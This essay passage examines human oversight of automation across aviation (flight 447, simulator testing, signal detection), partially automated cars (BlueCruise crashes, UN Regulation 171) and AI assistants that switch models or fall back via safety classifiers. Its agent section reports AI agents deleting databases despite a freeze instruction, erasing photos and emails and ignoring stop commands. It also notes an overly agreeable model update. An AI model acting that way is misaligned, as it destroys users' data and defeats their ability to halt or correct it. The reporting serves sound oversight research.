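Unclear authority may have made this harder. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced copilot in charge, but after the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced copilot took the lead without formally taking command. Since 2010, Air France has required the captain to name a relief pilot, who sits in the left seat and monitors.

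EASA's 2010 flight-manual procedure also told crews not to re-engage the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent with the flight for 30 seconds. A crew can remember and apply this rule without understanding the computers, but it covers only whether the returning data are valid. On flight 447, the stall warning had already been sounding for 25 seconds by the time two airspeeds had stayed correct that long.

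### Three ways to test an overseer

Airlines and researchers have three main ways to test whether a person can judge automated guidance, and each changes the task it is meant to measure.

To test mode awareness, the examiner can freeze the simulator, hide the displays, and ask which mode is active and what the system will do next. If the displays stay visible, the questions only test whether the pilot can find the answers. The first answer shows whether the pilot knows the current mode, and the second shows whether the pilot understands it. The examiner can check both against the simulator's records. A pilot guessing among four modes will be right a quarter of the time, so one right answer is weak evidence that the pilot knew the mode. The pause also gives an overloaded pilot time to think, and after the first pause the pilot knows that the examiner is interested in modes.

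An examiner can ask the pilot for a prediction while the task continues, such as "At what altitude will we level off?" This tests whether the pilot can combine knowledge of the system with its current state, and it sounds like normal cockpit conversation. The main drawback is that the question can prompt the pilot to correct the mistake it was meant to reveal. A pilot who had forgotten about the altitude target may look at the annunciator, notice the problem and give the right answer.

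An examiner can test pilots by presenting wrong guidance. The examiner brings the flight director back with an unsuitable target or false airspeeds and records whether the pilot follows it. This measures what the pilot does and doesn't interrupt them until they notice something. But it doesn't show why a pilot didn't follow the guidance, so a pilot who understood the mode and one who never looks at the bars would both pass. The test also gives a clean result only once per pilot and is safe only in a simulator.

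The methods work best together, with the questions last, because asking them first would warn the pilot. An examiner can present the wrong guidance without comment, record the pilot's response, and then stop the simulator and ask about the mode.

### Why a test needs both good and bad guidance

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case from how willing that person is to respond. Suppose every display gives an overseer an overall impression of how sound the guidance is. Sound guidance makes a better impression on average, but some unsound guidance makes a better impression than some sound guidance. The overseer follows the guidance if the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

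The hit rate here is the share of sound guidance that the overseer follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unsound guidance that the overseer follows. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions made by sound and unsound guidance. Its unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much impressions vary. If both kinds vary equally and follow a bell curve,

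*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and 90% gives 1.28.

Overseer A follows 90% of sound guidance and 60% of unsound guidance, so A's sensitivity is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Overseer B follows 90% of sound guidance and 20% of unsound guidance, so B's sensitivity is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Overseer C follows 90% of both, so C's sensitivity is zero.

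| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows sound guidance | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows unsound guidance | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 1.03 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Correct if all guidance is sound | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct if half is unsound | 65% | 85% | 50% |

If a test contains only sound guidance, all three get the same expected score, however long the test lasts. It measures only their willingness to follow guidance. A test with only unsound guidance would give full marks to an overseer who rejected everything.

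An examiner also needs many unsound displays to measure one person's sensitivity, although only the first will surprise that person. If A and B each faced ten, B would follow fewer than A about 96% of the time. If they each faced only three, B would follow at least as many as A in about a quarter of tests.

Researchers can avoid this by giving each pilot one surprise and combining the results of many pilots. An airline can then learn how well its training works on average, but not which pilots are like A and which are like B.

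### Rare failures

In service, unsound guidance is far rarer than in any practical test. If one display in 1,000 is unsound and B keeps the same criterion as in the test, then out of 100,000 displays B would reject 80 of the 100 unsound ones, but also 9,990 sound ones. Fewer than one rejection in a hundred would be correct, and B would soon learn to follow nearly all guidance.

That would be reasonable if all mistakes were equally harmful. With B's sensitivity, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes would catch only about 1.4% of unsound guidance. If following unsound guidance did 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting sound guidance, the best criterion would catch about 86% of unsound guidance and reject 14% of sound guidance. A pilot's response therefore depends on how often guidance fails and how much harm it can do, as well as on how well the pilot can tell sound guidance from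 unsound. A pilot who does well in a simulator full of failures may be much less suspicious on an ordinary flight.

Expectations also affect what pilots think has gone wrong. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* notes that pilots in a simulator quickly assume the slightest abnormality on take-off is an engine failure, whereas many other surprises happen on real take-offs.

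Pilots can't rely on experience to correct this. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, down from 40 in 1959. At the recent rate, a pilot who made 300 flights a year for 35 years would have about a one in 680 chance of being on a flight with a fatal accident. Serious failures that end safely are more common, but many pilots will meet a given failure only in training, if at all.

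### How long training lasts and how far it transfers

The experiments provide little evidence of how long the benefits last. Landman and her colleagues tested their pilots soon after practice, and Gillen sampled crews right after their regular training, which he acknowledges may have made them more proficient than usual. The flight 447 copilots had practised the airspeed manoeuvre a few months before the accident. Airlines could measure the loss over time by testing half of a trained group immediately and the other half at the next annual session, so each pilot would face the surprise only once.

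It is just as important that training transfers to situations people have not rehearsed. In the FAA-funded review *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that growing automation gives aircraft too many possible states for checklists to cover. They predict that unexpected events will become rarer and more varied as automation improves. That would make it harder to choose what to rehearse and make past accidents a less reliable guide.

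Varied practice might make pilots better at handling surprises in general. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* suggests that it could reduce pilots' startle in real emergencies. The false-airspeed test in Landman's experiment showed no sign of this after a single session, but repeated sessions might have a larger effect.

The stronger evidence, from the pilots who had practised with uneven thrust, supports teaching a principle in varied forms. For automated guidance, a suitable principle would be that visible guidance isn't necessarily safe to follow. Instructors could make the bars return with sound guidance on some occasions and unsound guidance on others, without telling pilots which to expect. If the guidance were always unsound, pilots could succeed by rejecting every display.

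## Evidence from partially automated cars

Unlike airline pilots, who train for the automation they use, drivers can use a car's automated functions on the day they collect it, often without instruction. These functions also stop and resume, as aircraft automation does.

### What a driver has to tell apart

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Engineers rank driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car needs no driver. A car that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring is at Level 2.

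| Function | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Controls speed and gap | Steer and watch the road |
| Level 2, hands required | Controls speed and gap, and steers | Hold the wheel and watch the road |
| Level 2, hands-free | Controls speed and gap, and steers | Watch the road |
| Level 3 | Drives and watches the road, within limits | Be ready to take over when asked |

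On a clear motorway, the last three feel much the same to the driver. They differ mainly in what the driver has to do.

According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford's BlueCruise has separate dashboard icons for its hands-required and hands-free modes. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped motorways and at speeds up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, BlueCruise automatically switches to the hands-required mode. The car keeps steering, but the driver has to hold the wheel.

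Lane centring can also pause while speed control stays on. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for approving Level 2 systems, calls a function "active" when it is assisting the driver and "stand-by" when it is switched on but not controlling anything. A function on stand-by is "passive" if it could start assisting at once and "inactive" if some condition prevents it. For example, if the camera cannot detect the lane markings, lane centring can become inactive while the car continues at its set speed, then resume when the camera detects them again.

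A driver may not feel the pause at first, because a car on a straight road keeps going straight for a moment. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is centred in a 3.66-metre lane, travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and pointing half a degree away from the lane's direction. It drifts sideways at about 0.26 metres per second and reaches the lane marking after a little over three seconds.

### Reading a Mercedes display

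The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, tested whether people could recognise such pauses. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint, with the dashboard display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Participants saw either a simple or a complex version of the display, and half got a brief introduction to its icons first. After each video, the researchers asked what the automation had been doing.

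*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that almost everyone could tell when cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most people who had not received the introduction struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. Many who had received it could tell, but they often couldn't explain why it was inactive. The simpler display did not make lane centring easier to use.

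The display signalled the pause partly by removing the lane lines. The results for untrained participants fit Sarter and Woods's suspicion that removing something is a poor way to signal a fault. A short introduction helped people notice the change, which is encouraging because a dealer could provide one. But a driver who doesn't know why steering assistance stopped will struggle to predict when it will stop again.

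Most participants, with or without the introduction, struggled when a vehicle ahead was still beyond the system's detection range. The dashboard then shows no vehicle, just as it does when the road is empty. The display is inadequate on its own by the test that Degani and colleagues proposed, because these two situations can require different responses. A better icon cannot solve this because the system has no information about the vehicle, so the driver has to look through the windscreen.

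The study probably overestimates how well real drivers would do in one respect, because the participants only had to watch and soon knew what the questions would be about. However, they couldn't feel the steering wheel or the car's movement, and those cues might have helped them.

Some drivers may misunderstand their role before they see any display. IIHS also asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without naming the car brands. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

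### Experiments with changing modes

*Adaptive automation* describes an experiment in which the automation switched itself on and off while drivers were distracted by changing a CD, a stand-in for tasks such as texting. A status bar in the middle of the dashboard showed whether the automation had control, but the researchers concluded that drivers found it hard to tell while changing the CD. They explain this by the theory that two visual tasks compete for the same mental resources. Because the automation was meant for distracted drivers, a status display they had to look at suited it poorly. A sound or vibration might have worked better.

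A more recent simulator experiment, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), compared where people looked during manual driving, handover to the automation, automated driving and takeover. They looked at the speedometer sooner in manual driving and during handover than in automated driving, and at the central mirror sooner during handover and takeover than in manual driving. People seem to adjust their scanning to the mode, which makes sense if they know which mode they are in. A driver who wrongly thought the automation was still on would probably be slower to look at the speedometer.

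Clearer displays can reduce mode confusion, but they can also be harder to use. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* reviews work by Lee and colleagues, who designed a cruise-control interface with a formal method and tested it with drivers in a simulator. They found that a clear interface mattered as much as a correct and compact mental model. But to prevent confusion, they had to separate modes that a simpler display would have combined. This made the interface complicated, and a display that passes the formal test for distinguishing states can still take too long to read at 70 mph.

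### When assistance drops out in ordinary driving

Evidence from real roads is more reassuring about dropouts that the system announces. The *naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions* from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, followed people in everyday driving. Drivers responded well to the system's requests to intervene, none of which was associated with a crash or near-crash.

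The whole data set contained five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and their rate was not statistically related to how much of the automation was on. But 71 events are too few to rule out a substantial effect. If they had split evenly between automated and manual driving over equal distances, the true rate with automation could have been from about 37% lower to 59% higher than without it. Drivers' good response to requests is also weak evidence of how they would respond to a lane-centring pause that the car signals only by removing lines from the dashboard.

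IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The second comparison is less surprising, since a car without steering assistance soon drifts out of its lane if the driver lets go.

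In an on-road study that the NTSB cites, Mueller and others (2025) found that drivers using a hands-required system received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Some drivers may have come to treat the warning as a routine reminder to touch the wheel, which would make it less effective at alerting them that something had changed.

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* argues that drivers' mental models become more accurate the more they use a system, but the NTSB argues that drivers learn which stretches of road the car can handle alone and then stop paying attention on them. Both can be true, since a driver may correctly learn that the car almost always copes on a straight, quiet motorway, and so be looking elsewhere when it fails.

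### Two fatal BlueCruise crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford's driver nor its systems braked or steered before the impact.

The Ford driver told police at the scene that BlueCruise had been on, and the vehicle's data confirm this, so he apparently knew which mode the car was in. Investigators know less about what he expected BlueCruise to do if a vehicle was blocking the lane. He told Ford two weeks later that he had "definitely" been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the navigation screen. He declined the NTSB's interview requests through his lawyer.

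Data from earlier in the trip show that the driver could respond quickly to a mode change. Twice, as BlueCruise went from hands-free to hands-required mode, a visual message gave him the simple task of holding the wheel, and the system detected his hands within two seconds. These are only two events, and the data don't show whether he or the system started the changes.

The driver-facing camera recorded a different pattern just before the crash, when the driver looked at the road for one second of the last five, spread over three glances. He had received two alerts to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems slightly high, because he must have looked away at least 34 seconds before the crash to trigger the first alert. Within the last 30 seconds, the data support a minimum of about ten seconds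 looking away.

The driver may also not have known that above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control doesn't slow the car for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, can respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford said it would not expect this generation of the technology to do so in conditions like these.

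The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph limit. BlueCruise could be in the same mode, with the same icon, at 60 and 75 mph, even though its cruise control would respond differently to a stopped car. A driver used to the car stopping behind queues at lower speeds might reasonably expect it to do the same on a fast motorway.

The NTSB says that the driver's lack of familiarity with the system was not a factor. That is fair if it means that he was used to BlueCruise, since he had bought the car new and it had covered almost 12,000 miles. It is less convincing as a claim about what he understood, because the manual left out a rule that affected this situation. Still, knowing the rule would have helped him only if it had made him watch the road more.

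The second crash happened in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stationary car, which struck another. Two people died. The camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position with another driver and a phone, the system classified him as looking at the road. Mumaw and Billman warned against inferring too much from where the eyes point, and in this crash the system was probably wrong even about what the driver was looking at.

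### What the NTSB found and what it recommended

The NTSB's findings on cause were:

- **San Antonio:** the driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and relied too much on the automation. The car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane.
- **Philadelphia:** the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. Excessive speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate speed management properly with BlueCruise.

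It also found that Ford's driver monitoring was inadequate. The system alerted the driver after five seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset the timer. In San Antonio, the system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

The NTSB asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and data recording in all new Level 2 cars, and asked the US Department of Transportation to write guidelines for designing these systems.

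None of the six new recommendations is to display the mode more clearly. This fits the findings, since both drivers were using the hands-free mode and the NTSB did not conclude that either was confused about it. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* quotes Ford as saying it would give the recommendations "serious" consideration. Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol.

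### How drivers differ from pilots

Pilots have to train on the type of aircraft they fly, but drivers usually get only a manual and perhaps a demonstration. UNECE acknowledges that its rules can't guarantee that drivers read or understand the material. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026) is a preliminary study for developing training "that drivers will use".

Drivers also have less time to respond than an airline crew in cruise, which often has a few minutes. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, a simulator study of Level 3 driving, drivers had 45 seconds to take over at the planned end of an automated stretch and eight seconds after an unexpected event, such as the loss of a sensor. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 270 metres in eight seconds. A Level 2 system may give no warning if it doesn't detect the hazard.

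Level 2 systems also vary widely, and people may switch between them when they rent or borrow a car. No Level 2 system is fully self-driving, but in a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), also cited by the NTSB, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating theirs as if it were.

Drivers have some advantages over airline pilots. They steer and brake by hand far more often than most pilots fly by hand at high altitude, can usually see the hazard directly, and can slow down or stop.

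The evidence from cars matches several cockpit findings. Drivers fail to notice when a function quietly becomes inactive, and those who do notice may not know why it did. They can become comfortable with automation without learning its limits. None of these studies tested the closest equivalent of flight 447, in which a driver follows assistance that has returned with a different target. The BlueCruise crashes are not examples of this, because the hands-free mode was on and the drivers failed to watch the road.

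### Rules on status and disengagement

UN Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024. It requires manufacturers to have strategies for ensuring mode awareness and avoiding overreliance. Its original text includes several more specific requirements:

- When the system detects that a function is outside its operating limits, the function must go to stand-by and the system must notify the driver immediately.
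- If the system detects that the car is approaching such a limit, it must inform the driver with appropriate lead time.
- The manufacturer must prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active modes.
- If the car starts to drift over a lane marking at the limits of its steering assistance, the driver must get a visual warning together with a sound or vibration.
- When the driver switches the system off, no other function may automatically take over continuous control of speed or steering.

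The last requirement prevents a driver from unknowingly leaving cruise control on when they think they have switched off the whole system. The rule against rapid switching addresses a problem that the crew of flight 447 had with their flight director bars. But the duty to notify depends on the system detecting its own limits. The regulation allows for cases where the system can't, but the manufacturer must then justify why this doesn't make it unsafe.

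The regulation also requires the system to adopt a new speed limit that is lower than the speed the system is currently allowed to reach. The driver must get a sound or vibration when the detected limit changes, but can switch this signal off permanently. Suppose a driver has set 100 km/h on a 120 km/h road and enters an 80 km/h zone, so the target speed falls to 80. When the limit returns to 120, the target could stay at 80, go back to 100 or rise to 120, and the regulation doesn't seem to specify which. It leaves the manufacturer to document the behaviour and demonstrate it to the approval authority.

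These rules are still changing. The United Nations (2025) has issued a notice of amendments to the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists proposals from May 2026 to revise the original text, including its paragraphs on operating limits and loss of steering assistance. There are also two later series of amendments alongside that text, so the requirements for a car depend on which version applies to it.

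Europe also has stricter tests of driver monitoring. The car-safety programme Euro NCAP expects an alert after three seconds of looking away, compared with five on the Ford. For its top rating, a system must also detect when repeated glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. Such a system might well have given the San Antonio driver another warning, since none of his last three looks at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds.

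The United States has no comparable federal standard for driver monitoring and no federal guidelines for Level 2 systems. IIHS and Consumer Reports rate them independently, and both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems.

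## AI assistants: changing models, changing modes and withdrawn advice

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can also change while somebody is using them. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer what a user types. Both companies offer several models that differ in ability, speed and cost, and a single conversation can switch between them. The user keeps typing into the same box and gets back similarly fluent prose.

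Such a change works like a mode change, since the same request now leads to different behaviour, and it is often an indirect one.

### What makes an assistant change models

OpenAI made automatic switching a central part of GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower "reasoning" model for harder problems, and software called a router that picks between them. The router's choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". Once users reach their usage limits, smaller versions of the models take over.

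Paying users now make more of this choice themselves. They use a slider to set how much thinking ChatGPT does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* as of late November 2026. ChatGPT still makes some changes automatically. For example, when subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, it switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. Business accounts also have a setting that lets ChatGPT do additional thinking while the user has "Instant" selected.

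Claude changes models mainly for safety reasons. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are smaller AI programs that look for risky content, on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists what they look for on its most capable public models, Fable 5 and 5.1:

- offensive hacking techniques;
- much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons;
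- attempts at distillation, which means using one model's output to train another;
- a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models.

When a classifier blocks a request, Claude usually runs it again on a less capable model. Biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

Whether a question triggers a change of model can depend on which model the user started with. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a biology question can make Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 5, but Opus 5 does not fall back for biology questions.

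| Change | Trigger | What the user sees | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, $200 plan | Weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance runs out | When the allowance resets, if ChatGPT has that information | Nobody until the reset, though the user can pick other models |
| Claude apps, Fable 5 and 5.1 | A classifier blocks the request | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered | The user, from the model menu |
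| Another company's product built on Claude | A classifier declines the request | Whatever that company chooses to display | The company's developers |

The last row is based on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers. When a Claude model refuses a request, the developer's software receives a refusal that names the policy area concerned, and the developer can set the software to retry on another Claude model. If a bank uses such software, its customers may never learn of the refusal or the change of model.

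### The dispute over GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it replaced most of ChatGPT's model menu with one system that switched between models automatically. It also removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked. Paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking.

The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that many users found the routing opaque and that it did not always pick the most capable model. OpenAI soon added three settings called Auto, Fast and Thinking. Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* reports that GPT-4o also came back for all paying users. The Decoder also reports a smaller change: hovering over the Regenerate button now showed which model had written an answer. Users could therefore check the model, but only if they already suspected something and knew where to look.

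Users complained again in September 2025, when OpenAI began testing a safety router. If a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. OpenAI had already said this might happen, but users reacted strongly when it did, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the test in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The switch was temporary, the router chose a model separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

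A temporary switch of this kind is close to what happened on flight 447, where the bars disappeared and returned without any action by the pilots. Claude's fallback works more like an autopilot that stays off until someone turns it back on. After a switch, the menu stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. That keeps the menu accurate, but a user who misses the notice could work with the weaker model for hours after a single blocked request. Switching back may not last, because the blocked request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing that message before switching back.

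OpenAI has since revised the routing several times. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), on 3 October 2025 it began sending distressed users to the fast GPT-5 Instant, which it had retrained for the purpose, instead of to reasoning models. On 11 December it stopped automatically switching people on the free and cheapest plans to reasoning, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports. A few months later, the Auto function had moved into a "Configure" menu. By June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* again described the default as "a single auto-switching system".

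Anyone who worked out in September which model handled a difficult conversation would have been wrong in October. OpenAI also kept training the original router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, so the router was constantly changing. Users who don't notice a weaker model don't switch away from it, so the router gets no correction from them.

The protests show that some people notice a change of model, but not how many, because people who didn't notice wouldn't have complained. Fans of GPT-4o may also have been reacting to its tone, which is easier to recognise than a drop in accuracy.

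### When the label stays the same

Early in 2026, ChatGPT users could choose how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a question. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for the Standard and Light settings after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking than before, although the setting's name had not changed.

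Something similar had happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI updated the model on April 25 and reversed that update on April 29 because the answers had become too agreeable, without changing the model's name either time.

The "Latest" option in ChatGPT is designed to switch users to a newer model when OpenAI releases one, while a user who selects GPT-5.6 Sol by name stays on that model. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on successor models, so a single conversation may contain advice from two models.

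Even a user who checks the documentation can end up unsure which model they are using. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced in October that free users would get GPT-6 Luna, but the help page from late November lists their model as GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have changed its plans, or one of the pages may be out of date.

Without a reliable label, users have to judge an AI assistant by its answers, which is harder than judging an aircraft by its behaviour. A crew that sees its aircraft climb through the assigned altitude knows at once that something is wrong. But a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and even a good model is sometimes wrong.

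Suppose a strong model answers 90% of somebody's questions correctly and its weaker substitute 80% (both figures are invented). The user thinks there is a 10% chance that the substitute is active and then catches a wrong answer. The chance that it is active rises only to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 0.18.

The user would have to check about 70 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Someone who asked three hard questions a day during the 25 days of reduced thinking, and verified every answer, would have reached that number just as OpenAI fixed the mistake.

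### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately hid a safeguard that altered answers to requests that looked like distillation. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations of the model, and Anthropic apologised, according to WinBuzzer (2026). It then promised that such requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

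Fortune (2026) reported wider anger about Fable's limits on AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, wrote a parody in which someone uses AI to study Alzheimer's disease and the model apologises for "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI side of the work.

The researchers had a strong case. Readers should respond differently to an answer from the full model and a deliberately weakened one, but the two looked alike, so the display failed the test that Degani and colleagues set for cockpit annunciators. Someone comparing several models would have published too low a score for Fable and had no way of knowing.

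Anthropic also had a reason for secrecy that aircraft designers don't have. An attacker who sees a notice learns that a classifier caught the request and can try another wording. WinBuzzer reports that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may block more innocent requests while the classifiers improve. Anthropic's current help pages suggest one substitute for secrecy. The company charges for some refused requests in order to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

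Honest users are better off being told when a classifier blocks their request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* repeats the commitment to notify them, and according to the help page, the answer is also labelled.

### Agents that plan and agents that act

An AI agent is an assistant that can take actions, such as editing files, running programs or buying things. Coding agents often draft a plan first and then carry it out. When the agent moves from planning to acting, the user's job changes from judging a proposal to supervising a machine that may already have changed something.

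It matters whether an agent waits for approval between showing a plan and acting on it. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5.4 Thinking describe an upfront plan that lets users "adjust course mid-response while it's working". The work continues whether or not anybody reads this plan, whereas a plan that needs approval holds up the work until the user approves it. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots and introduced in September 2026, keep working between conversations, and users define what they may do on their own.

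*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly documented incidents in which something went wrong between people and AI systems. The researchers sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, and separated incidents in which a person was involved in each contribution from those in which the system acted on its own. Every kind of failure occurred in both groups.

Several cases involving AI assistants are automation surprises. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to freeze all code and actions. He reasonably believed the agent was in a state where it would change nothing. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, like any other, and no separate mechanism enforced it.

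In another case, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until it had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. A director at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages.

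Wang and colleagues make the link to mode error and automation surprise themselves. They add that cockpit research dealt with trained operators and machines with fixed functions, where a person who missed a display could read it again, which is not possible with a deleted database.

The counts in this collection don't show how common each failure is. In 54 of the 60 incidents where people had no useful chance to step in, the system was working largely by itself, although such systems account for only about a third of the collection. This could be because agents act too fast for their users, or because journalists prefer stories like that of the Cursor agent that deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from these differences.

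The collection is also incomplete. They checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in it. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failures is probably more reliable than the numbers given for them.

### Does it help to know how the assistant works?

Pilots who understand their automation should be better at catching its mistakes. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same holds for people using a writing assistant, with 48 participants who knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

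Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. Whenever they pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

The people with the longer explanation understood the system better, but their letters contained more errors, a moderate difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results.

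There are good reasons not to make too much of this:

- The researchers looked at accepted suggestions only after seeing the surprising result, and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The share of accepted suggestions that were faulty did not differ significantly between the groups.
- A pilot study with eight people had pointed the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 22% of those accepted after the short explanation and 11% after the long one.
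- Two-thirds of the group with the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but 48 people are too few to rule it out.
- The longer video may simply have tired people before they started writing.

The main result on errors in the letters is less fragile than the rest. The researchers reported a one-sided test, which is questionable when a result goes against the prediction. But a two-sided test on the same figures would still put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 2.5%.

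Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it more. A simpler possibility is that the longer video misled viewers by explaining that the assistant filters its suggestions before showing them, since they could easily have concluded that the filter removes bad ones. If so, the extra information was accurate but left out what an overseer most needs to know, which is how the system fails. Mauro and colleagues wanted pilots to learn how each mode fails.

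The groups did not differ significantly in how readily they accepted suggestions overall. In terms of the signal detection test for pilots, this hints that any real difference was more in telling good suggestions from bad than in willingness to accept them. People did better than chance at telling them apart. If they had accepted suggestions at random, 40% of those they accepted would have been faulty, well above either figure in the pilot study.

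Misspelled words are among the easiest errors to see, though, and all participants noticed that the suggestions contained errors. An invented fact in a well-formed sentence has no such visible sign. The experiment also used the same assistant throughout, so it could not show whether people notice a change of model or how they write after the assistant is withdrawn.

### The three questions applied to an assistant

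Input validity covers everything the model has read, including files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message. An A330 removes its flight director bars when too few sensors agree, but an assistant with a missing or outdated source can still produce a confidently worded paragraph. Wang and colleagues include the example of a report that Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department for A$440,000, using a tool based on GPT-4o. The report contained fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, all of which looked real on the page. An academic outside the firm found them after publication.

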